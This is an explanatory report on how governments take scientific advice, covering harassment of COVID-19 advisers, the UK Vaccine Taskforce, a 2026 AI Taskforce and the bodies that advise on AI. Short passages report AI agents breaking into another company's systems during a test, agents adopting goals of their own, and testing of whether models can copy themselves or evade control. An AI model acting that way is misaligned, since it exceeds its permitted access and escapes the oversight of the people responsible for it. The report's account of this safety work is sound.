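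Scientists who did not appear with ministers on television also received abuse. Hallett quotes Julia Gog, a Cambridge mathematician on SAGE and SPI-M-O, who had never before received abuse from people who saw scientists as "fair game". Newspaper photographers waited outside some advisers' houses, and some coverage gave enough detail to identify a home address.

In Belgium, the virologist Marc Van Ranst had to hide in a safe house in 2021 after a far-right soldier with sniper training, who hated lockdowns, threatened to kill health professionals and disappeared. Searchers later found the soldier dead. The BBC's *Covid: Scientists targeted with abuse during pandemic* also describes two prominent German scientists who received bottles of clear liquid labelled "positive", with a note telling them to drink it.

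The most violent attack came well after the pandemic, on 8 August 2025, when a man opened fire on the CDC's headquarters in Atlanta from a pavement across the street. The Georgia Bureau of Investigation (2025) reported that police officer David Rose was killed and that the gunman also died. According to AVMA News' *Veterinarians impacted by shooting at CDC headquarters*, the man fired more than 500 shots and broke 150 windows in six buildings, but did not physically injure any CDC employees.

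Investigators found documents in his home that expressed discontent with COVID-19 vaccines. CBS News reports that he had recently talked about suicide and that people had contacted the police about this several weeks earlier. The documents are good evidence of his motive, but they do not show where his hostility to the vaccines came from.

### Criticism and abuse

Hallett calls disagreement with advisers "perfectly acceptable" but condemns personal attacks, abuse and threats. Many cases fall between a reasoned objection and a death threat. In *Public backlash against science communicators*, Mede and Volk (2026) studied how people distinguish acceptable criticism from abuse. In interviews across nine countries, they asked 15 university communications specialists, who often help scientists under attack, to judge three invented messages. One criticised a study's limitations, another alleged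 political bias and the third was a death threat.

The interviewees considered a message's argument and tone, how many such messages arrived, who sent them and whom they targeted. Tone mattered most to them, and they were more likely to reject a fair argument expressed rudely than a conspiracy theory expressed politely.

Government advisers should not dismiss criticism because of its tone, since they could then ignore critics who are angry and right. The highest curve of October 2020 was far too high, and a furious email telling a modeller so would have been fair criticism. An email that mentioned the street where the modeller lived would have been intimidation, even if it was courteous. Advisers should have to answer criticism of their work, however rude, but they should not have to put up with threats to themselves or their families.

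Researchers do not always separate threats from normal opposition. Glenn, Keogh and Aldridge (2026), in *Threats and harassment of public health officials in the United States*, counted 87 incidents in 50 newspaper articles from 2020 to 2023. These included 28 violent threats and 8 violent acts, but the study's definition of harassment also covered protests, lawsuits, dismissals and criticism by politicians, some of which are normal ways to oppose an official in a democracy. Glenn and colleagues also warn that their counts do not show how common harassment was, because newspapers report only some incidents.

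### What the surveys measured

In 2021 the journal Nature surveyed scientists who had spoken publicly about COVID-19, distributing the questionnaire with help from science media centres, which put journalists in touch with experts. Times Higher Education reports that of the 321 people who replied, 22 per cent had received threats of physical or sexual violence and 15 per cent death threats. Six people said they had been physically attacked.

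The survey's response rate is unclear because several organisations sent the invitations. Scientists with a bad experience may also have been more likely to reply, and everyone in the survey had chosen to speak in public. The results therefore show that dozens of scientists received serious threats, but not what proportion of scientists did.

The journal *Science* tried to reach a broader group in its own survey, published in 2022, by writing to 9,585 researchers who had published on COVID-19, whether or not they had spoken to the media. About 5 per cent (510) replied. Scimex's *Half of Covid-19 researchers say they never experienced harassment until the pandemic* reports that 38 per cent of respondents had experienced at least one type of attack and that two had moved to a safe house.

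With so few replies, the true figure could be very different. If none of the researchers who ignored the survey had experienced an attack, the proportion would be:

(0.38 × 510) / 9,585 ≈ 2 per cent

If all of them had, it would be 97 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone cannot narrow the range.

The best figures for public officials come from the United States. *Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials*, by Ward, Stone and colleagues, used a survey sent to all 2,430 local health departments in late 2020 and early 2021. Of the 583 that replied, 335 reported harassment and 88 reported direct threats to someone's safety or their family's. Even if no other department experienced harassment, about 14 per cent of all departments had experienced it within a year.

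| Who was surveyed | Replies | Response rate | Any attack or harassment | Threats of violence or to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists who had spoken publicly about COVID-19 | 321 | Unclear | 81% | 22% |
| Researchers who had published on COVID-19 | 510 | 5% | 38% | No comparable figure |
| US local health departments | 583 | 24% | 57% | 15% |

The percentages in the table are not directly comparable because the last row counts departments, not people, and its 57 per cent includes general hostility on social media. This hostility was the most common form of harassment aimed at the departments' leaders, and some of it was probably legitimate criticism.

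The first two rows probably differ because of how much public attention the respondents received. According to Scimex, researchers in the Science survey experienced more harassment if they received more attention in the news, on social media or as policy advisers. Comments on certain subjects also provoked harassment, such as the statement that there was not enough evidence to use the drug ivermectin against COVID-19. Government advisers often have a high profile and work on controversial subjects, so they probably face more abuse than most scientists, but none of these surveys measured them separately.

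Later research has not settled whether the pandemic made abuse more common. *Mental Health and Coping Strategies of Health Communicators Who Faced Online Abuse*, published in 2025, cites two American surveys. In 2019, 23 per cent of 464 doctors reported personal attacks on social media. In 2022, 64 per cent of 359 doctors, scientists and trainees reported social media harassment over their comments on COVID-19. Abuse probably increased, but the second survey covered a different group and a particularly contentious subject.

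### Why health officials left

Many American health officials left their jobs during the pandemic. By the summer of 2020, at least 27 in 13 states had resigned or lost their posts, according to Mello's *Attacks on Public Health Officials During COVID-19*. Relying mainly on press reports, Ward and colleagues found 222 departures by January 2021, including 120 resignations, 58 retirements and 20 dismissals.

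Ward and colleagues found reports of harassment in only 80 of their 222 cases, or 36 per cent, so harassment may not explain most of these departures. Even in those 80 cases, it may not have been the main reason. In their survey, only 25 of the 583 departments said that a leader had resigned, been reassigned or been dismissed because of political pressure or conflict. However, CIDRAP's *Public health officials detail threats, changed landscape post-pandemic* says that threats to officials' safety and well-being led up to 30 per cent to leave.

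The press reports also covered 34 officials who had seemed likely to leave but stayed, 32 of whom had experienced harassment. Journalists had little reason to write about officials who stayed and had no trouble, so the reports can't be used to estimate how harassment affected the chance of leaving.

It is hard to separate harassment from other causes of resignations, as in a case described by Glenn and colleagues. A man asked the sheriff to provide weapons and a place for a duel with Tamalee St. James Robinson, a local public health officer. She later resigned, overwhelmed by hate mail, hostile Facebook posts and protests outside her office, but also by the pandemic workload.

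Whatever the cause, the departures left some places with less expert advice. In Kansas, 51 local health officials left between March 2020 and August 2021. *Reasons for Turnover of Kansas Public Health Officials during the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that 29 of the 41 counties affected were rural or very sparsely populated. Several other states responded to departures by putting one official in charge of multiple counties.

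### How harassment could change advice

The best-supported effect of harassment is that it discourages scientists from speaking in public. Cosmos reports that, in surveys, about 40 per cent of Australian scientists and 60 per cent of those elsewhere said abuse had affected their willingness to talk to the media. In Nature's survey, scientists who were abused most often were the most likely to say this. These are self-reports, and nobody checked how many interviews the scientists later refused.

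Some scientists did withdraw. Andrew Hill had written a favourable review of ivermectin but changed his mind after finding that some of the underlying data were untrustworthy. People sent him pictures of hanged Nazi war criminals and threatened his family, and he left social media. His case is especially worrying because advisers are supposed to revise their views when the evidence changes.

All 15 people interviewed by Mede and Volk knew or suspected that scientists had censored themselves, but they rarely described the self-censorship as total or permanent. One interviewee described a Swedish scientist who announced he would stop researching COVID-19 but continued to write opinion articles and speak at public events.

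Harassment may also stop scientists from advising governments, but this is less certain. Devi Sridhar, who served unpaid on Scotland's advisory group and received death threats, told the Inquiry that she did not know whether she would do it again. Van-Tam feared that people would not want such jobs in another pandemic, and Hallett considers this a real risk. More than 350 scientists contributed to SAGE's work between January 2020 and February 2022, so the abuse did not prevent SAGE from finding experts during this pandemic. Some of them may refuse next time, and the government might not know why.

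There is even less evidence that threats lead advisers to soften what they say, and none of these studies compared what advisers said before and after they received threats. The psychologist Susan Michie said she received the most abuse after interviews about vaccination, masks or limits on social contact. An adviser with the same experience might begin to avoid those subjects or describe the evidence more vaguely.

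Threats may affect scientists' private advice less than their public statements. Whitty and Patrick Vallance presented SAGE's advice to ministers, so a frightened scientist could stop giving interviews and still argue freely in a meeting. The public would then lose more than ministers would, because it would hear less from the people who understood the evidence best.

### Naming advisers and protecting them

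Whitty supported publishing SAGE's advice but had doubts about naming its members. He argued that the harm might outweigh the benefits of transparency if publishing names exposed scientists or their families to attack, or made the best experts unwilling to help.

Advocates of openness replied that secrecy also causes harm. John Edmunds told the Inquiry that it "leads to speculation which can easily lead to distrust". The Inquiry also heard that most SAGE participants would have welcomed the publication of their advice. Publishing advisers' names also lets outsiders check whether they have financial interests and whether the group lacks an important discipline. Without SAGE's membership list, for example, outsiders could not have seen how many of its modellers came from the same few universities.

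Whitty's argument is strongest for scientists like Gog, who had little public profile before the pandemic. Keeping SAGE's list secret would not have protected the most prominent advisers, such as Whitty himself and Van-Tam, who appeared at televised press conferences. It might have directed more anger at the few advisers whom people could name. Secrecy about individuals would not have protected the CDC's staff in 2025 either, because the gunman attacked their workplace.

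Governments can publish a group's membership without revealing who argued for each view. They could name advisers by default but, when an adviser faces a credible threat, publish only that person's field and any conflicts of interest. This would let the public judge whether the group was balanced without helping anyone find a particular scientist.

Ministers could also reduce the danger by taking clear responsibility for their decisions instead of saying they are "following the science". Some American health officials told journalists that, especially in rural areas where people knew them personally, they had become the public face of policies they did not always have the power to decide.

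### Pay, support and security

Many scientists had little help when the abuse began. In the Science survey, fewer than 10 per cent of those who had been harassed received legal, technical, security or mental health support from their employers. Some employers may not have known about the abuse, since almost half of the people in Nature's survey who received abuse on their own social media accounts did not tell their employers. Vallance said that SAGE could not offer media training to all its participants early in the pandemic and had to rely on their universities.

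Most SAGE participants were also unpaid and kept their normal jobs. Catherine Noakes, an engineer who chaired one of SAGE's subgroups, said that some people in government seemed to forget that outside scientists had university jobs. Universities were given money to release staff, but it was far less than the value of the time those staff gave. Van-Tam, a full-time official, described working about 16 hours a day, seven days a week, at the beginning. If experts refuse to serve in the next emergency, overwork may be as much a reason as threats.

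Hallett therefore recommended that each of the UK's four governments give its scientific advisers standard terms of appointment. These would set out an adviser's role, responsibilities and likely time commitment, and provide for payment when the work takes advisers away from their main jobs. Advisers would also have access to support services, advice on personal and online security, and a procedure for reporting serious concerns.

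The UK Government replied in March 2026 that SAGE participants already receive written guidance on their role, dealing with the media, security and how to get counselling or other support. It promised to review and update participants' terms, conditions and support by 2027. It will also write guidance on when it might compensate universities, companies and other employers whose staff spend a lot of time on SAGE during a long emergency. Any payments would have to protect SAGE's independence.

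The government committed to less than Hallett wanted. It promised clear information on everything she listed, but it did not promise to pay anyone, and it discussed compensating employers rather than the scientists themselves. A university could use the money to hire someone to cover an adviser's teaching, but a self-employed expert would still lose income.

The security advice can help a scientist remove a home address from the internet or report a threatening message, but Whitty needed police protection. In its reply, the government does not explain who would decide whether another adviser needed the same protection, or how quickly it would arrive.

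## The Vaccine Taskforce of 2020 and the AI Taskforce of 2026

SAGE advised ministers but had no budget and did not implement anything. In spring 2020 Patrick Vallance proposed a team of specialists who would pick promising COVID-19 vaccines and negotiate to buy them. The government set up the Vaccine Taskforce in its business department in early April, because it doubted that civil servants alone knew enough to secure vaccines quickly. In 2026 another government cited the Vaccine Taskforce as a model for an AI taskforce, which it appointed Vallance to chair.

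### How the Vaccine Taskforce worked

Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor, sat on a board of outside experts advising the first team. In *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* (2025), she recalls that the team lacked industry expertise. On 5 May 2020 the health secretary, Matt Hancock, asked her on Boris Johnson's behalf to chair a revised taskforce led by people from industry.

She reported directly to Johnson and was not accountable to the business or health departments, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020). A senior official answered to the business department for the taskforce's performance, though the details of that job were not agreed until November. By December the taskforce had the equivalent of about 200 full-time staff, about 80 of them from outside the civil service.

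In April 2020 around 190 possible vaccines were in development worldwide. The UK Vaccine Taskforce dropped those that could not start clinical trials that year, which left about 50. It cut the list to 23 based on the immune response each vaccine might produce and whether the company could deliver what it promised, and then began detailed checks on 12. It put Pfizer ahead of Moderna because Moderna's doses were likely to arrive up to four months later.

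Nobody knew which vaccines would work, so the taskforce bought several. Suppose each vaccine has a one in three chance of working in time. A government that orders one will probably get nothing, but if it orders five, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (2/3)^5 ≈ 87 per cent

This holds only if the vaccines succeed or fail independently. Two vaccines made by the same method may share a flaw, so the taskforce chose different types. By 8 December 2020 it had contracts for 267 million doses at an expected cost of £2.9 billion.

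| Developer | How the vaccine works | Doses ordered | Contract signed | UK approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford University and AstraZeneca | A harmless virus carries a coronavirus gene | 100 million | August 2020 | December 2020 |
| Valneva | Inactivated coronavirus | 60 million | September 2020 | April 2022, after the government had cancelled its order |
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA, genetic instructions for making a viral protein | 40 million | October 2020 | December 2020 |
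| Novavax | A viral protein made in a factory | 60 million | October 2020 | February 2022 |
| Moderna | mRNA | 7 million | November 2020 | January 2021 |

The Valneva and Novavax vaccines, which made up 120 million of the doses, came too late for the main vaccination campaign of 2021. The taskforce had accepted that some of the vaccines it backed would fail. It agreed to pay £914 million before the regulator had approved any vaccine, and only one of the five contracts promised a full refund if approval never came. The government also agreed to cover the companies' costs if people sued over side effects, with no upper limit in four of the contracts. The business department had estimated that the benefits of the taskforce's work would be between £11 billion, about twelve times the upfront payments, and £231 billion.

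Bets like these had to be approved quickly. The Treasury let the business department spend up to £150 million on a single investment without Treasury approval, up from £70 million. Larger proposals still needed a full business case, but the department's committee reviewed them in seven to nine days instead of four weeks. A new panel of four ministers then reviewed them and approved every vaccine contract. Bingham's team therefore had great influence over what the government bought, but ministers made the final decision.

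The Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on vaccines on 16 April 2026. In her *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, Hallett praises the Vaccine Taskforce's "excellent work" and the decision to fund vaccines that might fail. The UK began vaccinating on 8 December 2020, before any other European country. She cites an estimate that the vaccines saved almost 450,000 lives in England by March 2023.

That estimate measures the value of the vaccines rather than the taskforce. Without the taskforce, Britain would still have received vaccines, but probably later and in smaller quantities at first. Hallett also credits decades of earlier research, existing scientific networks and a regulator that found quicker ways to assess the trials.

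Comparing the taskforce with the parallel effort to find drugs gives some idea of what it added. A lawyer for Clinically Vulnerable Families, a campaign group, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the drugs programme had been slower and more bureaucratic than the vaccine programme, which had received the highest possible priority, independence and funding. However, the lawyer was arguing a case, and finding a drug is a different problem from buying a vaccine. One of the pandemic's most valuable treatments, the cheap steroid dexamethasone, came from a clinical trial and did not require a negotiator like Bingham.

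### Criticisms and replies

Johnson appointed Bingham without an open competition, and her husband, Jesse Norman, was a Treasury minister. Her defenders said that a competition would have taken months, that she was well qualified and that she worked unpaid. Norman was not on the panel that approved the contracts. These points defend her appointment well, but they are weak support for the general practice of appointing people without a competition. In the same month the government chose Dido Harding in the same way to run its contact tracing service, and MPs later found no clear evidence of how effective the service was.

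Financial interests were harder to avoid, because most people who know how to develop and manufacture vaccines have worked for companies that do. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) heard that Bingham remained a managing partner at SV Health Investors. In September 2020 the Daily Telegraph reported that Vallance, who had run research at the drug company GSK, still held about £600,000 of its shares. GSK and Sanofi were developing a vaccine that the taskforce planned to buy. The government replied that Vallance had no part in commercial decisions.

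Having ministers approve each contract gave some protection against favouritism. But the auditors found that the taskforce had not scored the vaccines on a common scale, which made it harder to compare how each was chosen. Officials explained that ministers had to decide as information arrived and could not wait to compare every type. A short written reason for each choice would have taken little time and given outsiders something to check.

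The Sunday Times reported in November 2020 that the Vaccine Taskforce had spent £670,000 on public relations consultants. The taskforce's supporters said it had to recruit volunteers for vaccine trials, including older people and members of ethnic minorities. The trials did need these volunteers, but the health department was already responsible for communicating with the public about vaccination.

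Public Health England, which would have to store and distribute the vaccines, warned that people with experience of running vaccination programmes were not always represented on the taskforce's senior boards. Neither it nor the National Health Service had a regular senior seat on the main board until September 2020. Specialists in buying vaccines could easily have overlooked how a clinic would use one that had to be stored below −60°C.

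The most lasting criticism of the taskforce concerns what happened after the emergency. According to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*, its objectives included obtaining vaccines for the UK, providing for other countries and strengthening domestic capacity. Before the pandemic, the UK had limited vaccine manufacturing and could not make mRNA vaccines. The taskforce put £93 million into finishing and expanding a national vaccine manufacturing centre, but in 2022 the centre's owners sold the unfinished building to the American company Catalent. The taskforce closed in September 2022. The BMJ reports that witnesses at a parliamentary inquiry feared the country was losing what it had gained, and that one proposed remedy was a permanent national vaccine agency.

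The government had a ten-year agreement with Moderna, which opened an mRNA vaccine factory in Oxfordshire in 2025, but a factory does not replace a team that knows how to choose and buy vaccines. Hallett recommended a panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee the country's readiness, and warned that its capability must not be allowed "to wither".

### The AI Taskforce

On 24 July 2026 Andy Burnham's government announced an AI Taskforce in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Its remit is to direct the government's AI strategy, increase economic growth and get public services to use AI. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) explicitly compares it with the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, whose success it attributes to "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister".

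Accountability is less clear in the new body. Vallance, as chair, reports to Burnham. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads the Taskforce and attends cabinet. The Taskforce reports both to Narayan and to the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo. If Vallance and Narayan disagree about what to do first, it is not obvious who decides.

The Cabinet Office also says Vallance is best known for his "leadership" of the Vaccine Taskforce. He proposed and advised it, but Bingham chaired it. The difference matters because Bingham came from the relevant industry. Vallance has worked in medicine, government and the drug industry, but not at an AI company. He may therefore have fewer conflicts of interest than Bingham had, but he will depend more on others to tell him when an AI company is exaggerating.

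Responsibility for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and advises ministers on their risks, moved from the science department to the same office.

The Taskforce's first public steps were mostly appointments. In August the government chose Ollie Ilott, a former director of the institute, to run the Taskforce as its senior official (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026). In September it made Jade Leung vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the Taskforce.

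Security featured more in ministers' speeches that autumn than in the July remit. Narayan spoke on 12 October about making Britain safer in the age of AI. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that people must always keep control of AI systems, and called on other countries to support that principle, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). It is not yet clear from these statements whether the Taskforce can change what departments do.

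### How far the comparison holds

The Vaccine Taskforce had to obtain one kind of product, which the health service already knew how to administer. The AI Taskforce is supposed to change how schools, hospitals and tax offices work, and these have different data, staff and legal duties, so buying the software may be the easiest part. Public Health England's 2020 complaint is therefore a more serious warning for AI, because a taskforce without nurses or caseworkers on its boards could buy systems that those staff cannot use.

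Success in 2020 was also easy to recognise. Bingham's team could count the doses of approved vaccine and note the date they arrived. Its record was much weaker on its less measurable aim of building lasting capacity. The July announcement set no target for the AI Taskforce. Growth would be a poor target because it takes years to appear and has many causes. Counting how many civil servants use AI would be quicker, but a department could score well by giving everyone a chatbot, even if the chatbot made its decisions worse. A better test would be whether a particular service improved more in offices using the system than in those that had not yet adopted it, for example whether people received correct benefit decisions sooner.

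This part of the comparison holds better because AI companies do want to sell to the government. Ministers could copy the Vaccine Taskforce by buying from several suppliers, which would protect public services if one company failed or raised its prices. But Britain had more to offer vaccine companies than it has to offer AI companies. It could pay vaccine companies before they had an approved product and help them run trials, whereas the leading AI companies already have customers worldwide.

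A company can want to sell a product without wanting to disclose its faults. Even in 2020, a few drug companies did not respond when the business department asked for data. A company that wanted to sell a vaccine still had to give its trial results to the regulator, but no British regulator has to approve an AI model before its release.

A failed bet would also have different consequences. If a vaccine failed its trials, the government lost money but did not give the vaccine to the public. If an AI system wrongly rejects benefit claims, thousands of people may lose income before anyone notices. The AI Taskforce can copy the Vaccine Taskforce's willingness to fund projects that might fail, but it should try them on a small scale first so that it can find and reverse failures.

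### Promotion and security advice in one office

Bingham could promote vaccines energetically because her team did not decide whether they were safe. The medicines regulator made that decision, a separate committee advised on who should receive the vaccines first, and neither had to defend the taskforce's purchases.

The AI arrangement brings promotion and security advice closer together. Suppose the AI Security Institute found that a model chosen for hospitals could be tricked into revealing patients' records. Publishing the finding or delaying the project would embarrass the office responsible for both the project and the security advice. Officials might sincerely conclude that the problem was manageable and recommend that Burnham go ahead with extra safeguards. He would receive a judgement that already balanced the danger against the benefits, much as Swedish ministers did from their public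 health agency, and would not know how serious the institute thought the danger was.

Similar conflicts at MAFF and at Japan's nuclear regulator are a reason to worry about this. Officials there had a reason to hope the risk was small, and that was enough to leave the public poorly protected, even if nobody lied.

There is a reasonable case for the new arrangement. The science department had also promoted AI, so the institute did not have a neutral home there either. It is now closer to the prime minister, who can act on a warning faster than a science minister could. Someone also has to weigh growth against security, and an elected leader is the right person to do it. Leung's two posts should at least ensure that somebody raises security when the Taskforce makes its plans.

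But those benefits depend on Burnham hearing the institute's view before the people responsible for adoption can revise it. Vallance is not well placed to guarantee that because, although he provided independent advice as GCSA, as chair he has promised to "make sure we deliver" on AI's potential. Burnham could keep both bodies in his office and still hear from them separately if the institute's leaders reported directly to him and published their findings, except for details that would help an attacker.

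## Bodies that advise governments on AI, 2023 to 2026

At the end of November 2026 the AI Security Institute gave Prime Minister Andy Burnham its view in writing, and he asked the institute to publish it. Its director and research director wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this seemed to be speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, a passage that Self (2026) quotes in *Burnham* as their main judgement. They added that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way.

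Burnham included the caveat when he read this judgement to MPs, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). In 1989, by contrast, ministers dropped Southwood's caveat about BSE within weeks. But "highly uncertain" could mean a chance of one in ten or one in two, and Burnham had to guess which the institute meant.

The same day, he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed to that decision, because he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, and a cyberattack, which he thought AI tools had enabled, had just disrupted the work and pensions department.

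The institute is one of six main sources of official or international advice on AI.

| Body | Who chooses its people | Access to AI models | Output | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The UK government, as employer | Before release, if companies agree | Tests, research and briefings | Continuous |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The Commerce Department, as employer | Before release, if companies agree | Tests and voluntary standards | Continuous |
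| PCAST | The US president | None of its own | Recommendations to the president | No fixed timetable |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission, after an open call | Can ask the Commission to demand documents | Advice and formal alerts | Officials have two weeks to handle an alert |
| UN scientific panel | The UN General Assembly | None of its own | Reports and short briefs | Yearly, with briefs in between |
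| International AI Safety Report | A chair and writing team, with advisers nominated by governments | None of its own | A review of published research | Yearly, with shorter updates |

### The British and American testing institutes

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In mid-2026 it had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it was testing leading models before and after their release. It studies, for example, how much a model can help with a cyberattack and whether a model can copy itself or evade control. The institute can run an experiment to answer a minister's question, whereas a committee like SAGE has to rely on existing research.

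*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but points out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model.

The United States set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI became the industry's main contact in government for testing. It also writes voluntary standards and assesses threats to national security, such as AI's potential to help people make biological weapons.

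CAISI evaluates foreign models too. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than leading American ones. The finding may well be right, but CAISI is also supposed to help American companies, so it had a reason to welcome the result. The department had created the institute without a specific act of Congress, which made it easy for Lutnick to change its priorities.

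The British and US governments have continued to work together. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that in October the British institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with their developers and the US government.

### PCAST's technology executives

On 25 March 2026 President Trump named the first 13 members of his new President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). Eight run, hold large stakes in or invest in companies that build AI or supply its chips and computers: Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sergey Brin of Google, Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, Michael Dell of Dell, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD and the investor Marc Andreessen. Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard run nuclear energy companies. David Friedberg has a background in agricultural technology, and Fred Ehrsam co-founded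 a cryptocurrency exchange. The physicist John Martinis is the only university scientist.

In Trump's first term, by comparison, eight of the 15 people who served on PCAST were university scientists and only two were chief executives (Taylor, 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*). Under other recent presidents, members from industry were more often heads of research than heads of companies.

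The administration gave its reasons publicly. David Sacks, a co-chair of the council, said it would recommend policies to ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI. His co-chair, Michael Kratsios, said it would also consider what new technologies meant for American workers. These members can probably tell Trump more than most professors could about how quickly the country could build data centres or what is holding up chip production.

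Members of the new PCAST are less suited to advising the president on whether the government should delay a dangerous model, because several of their companies would lose money if it did. Eisenhower valued PSAC because its members had no programme of their own to defend. Even honest members of the new PCAST could give poor advice, because a shared outlook can make an industry's risks seem smaller, as it did among Japan's nuclear regulators.

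The White House said that the council could have up to 24 members and that Trump would soon appoint more. Even if all 11 remaining places went to university scientists, they and Martinis would make up only half the council.

### The EU panel's power to raise an alert

The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of a scientific panel on 1 June. Its 60 members serve two-year terms and advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that applies the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. They applied through an open call, the method Hallett wanted the UK to use for SAGE's register of experts.

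*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars panel members from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their judgement. They must also publish their interests. No European country may have more than three members, and at least four-fifths of the panel must come from the EU or its close partners.

The panel's most unusual power is to issue a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk to the EU as a whole or meets the legal test for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A majority of members must vote for an alert, which means 31 if all the places are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to close the alert or act on it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that an alert allows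 the Commission to demand documents from the company, evaluate the model and request changes.

SAGE could begin work without being asked, but ministers did not have to reply by a set date. The EU's deadline for a reply makes a warning harder to ignore. Panel members can also prepare a warning without being asked, but they are paid only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

The panel may also struggle to get the evidence for an alert. If it needs a company's documents, the member leading the work needs the support of 20 members, a third of the panel. The AI Office then has up to two weeks to decide whether to ask for the documents. Only the lead member and two colleagues may read what the company sends, which protects trade secrets but means the other 57 could have to vote on an alert without seeing the main evidence for it.

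On 9 October 2026 the European Commission called a special meeting of the panel to discuss loss of control and AI systems that improve themselves. Panel members then suggested questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel's known influence so far has come through these questions, not through an alert. On 23 November the panel was still deciding what its first work on subjects such as cyber risk should cover.

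### Speed and independence at the UN

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members. They serve as individuals and cover only non-military uses of AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. It writes short briefs on new problems and a longer yearly report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it.

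The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares the panel with the IPCC. Governments review the IPCC's drafts and approve its summaries, and each cycle of reports takes six or seven years. The AI panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. It can work this fast partly because its findings do not need approval from governments or UN officials. But governments find it harder to disown an IPCC summary they have argued over line by line, and the AI panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its reports.

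When governments negotiated the panel's design, developing countries wanted a bigger role in guiding it and nominating experts. Richer countries opposed giving governments any way to influence it. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies from influencing it, yet four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. The EU's rules would exclude anyone employed by an AI provider. The UN's approach brings in people who know current systems, but makes the panel somewhat less independent.

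The UN scientific panel's preliminary report covered seven areas, from the economy to child safety (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), Salvaggio objects that the report defines AI without mentioning the people who build and train it, and so makes it harder to hold them responsible. He acknowledges that the report attributes most harm to design and deployment decisions.

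The panel's first brief, in September, partly answers him. It examined an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel thought that people had overlooked basic security, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned against treating that uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

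### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is older than the UN panel. Governments commissioned it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and Bengio chairs it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February.

A team of more than 30 people writes the report from existing research. Outside specialists check early drafts, and a combined draft then goes to advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and campaign groups. The writers consider all the comments but decide for themselves which to accept. AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute, provide the secretariat. The countries listed as nominating advisers include China but not the United States, although many researchers at American universities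 contributed.

The report makes no policy recommendations. If it did, a government that disliked one would have an excuse to reject the evidence as well. These governments want different things from AI. In forewords to the 2026 edition, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote about growth and public services, while India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, asked for fair access to data and computing power.

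Bengio and colleagues describe the main problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities grow quickly, but evidence about its risks appears slowly. A government that acts too early may lock in rules that do not work, and one that waits for proof may act too late. The school-closure calculation has the same structure. Their report can help ministers estimate how likely a danger is, but ministers still have to decide how bad each kind of mistake would be.

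A yearly report also goes out of date. According to the 2026 edition, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier. At that rate, the true figure would be at least triple the published one by the time the next edition came out. Bengio's team therefore published two short updates between the first two editions that were quicker to write but covered less. The October 2025 update was on AI's abilities, and the November one was on safeguards.

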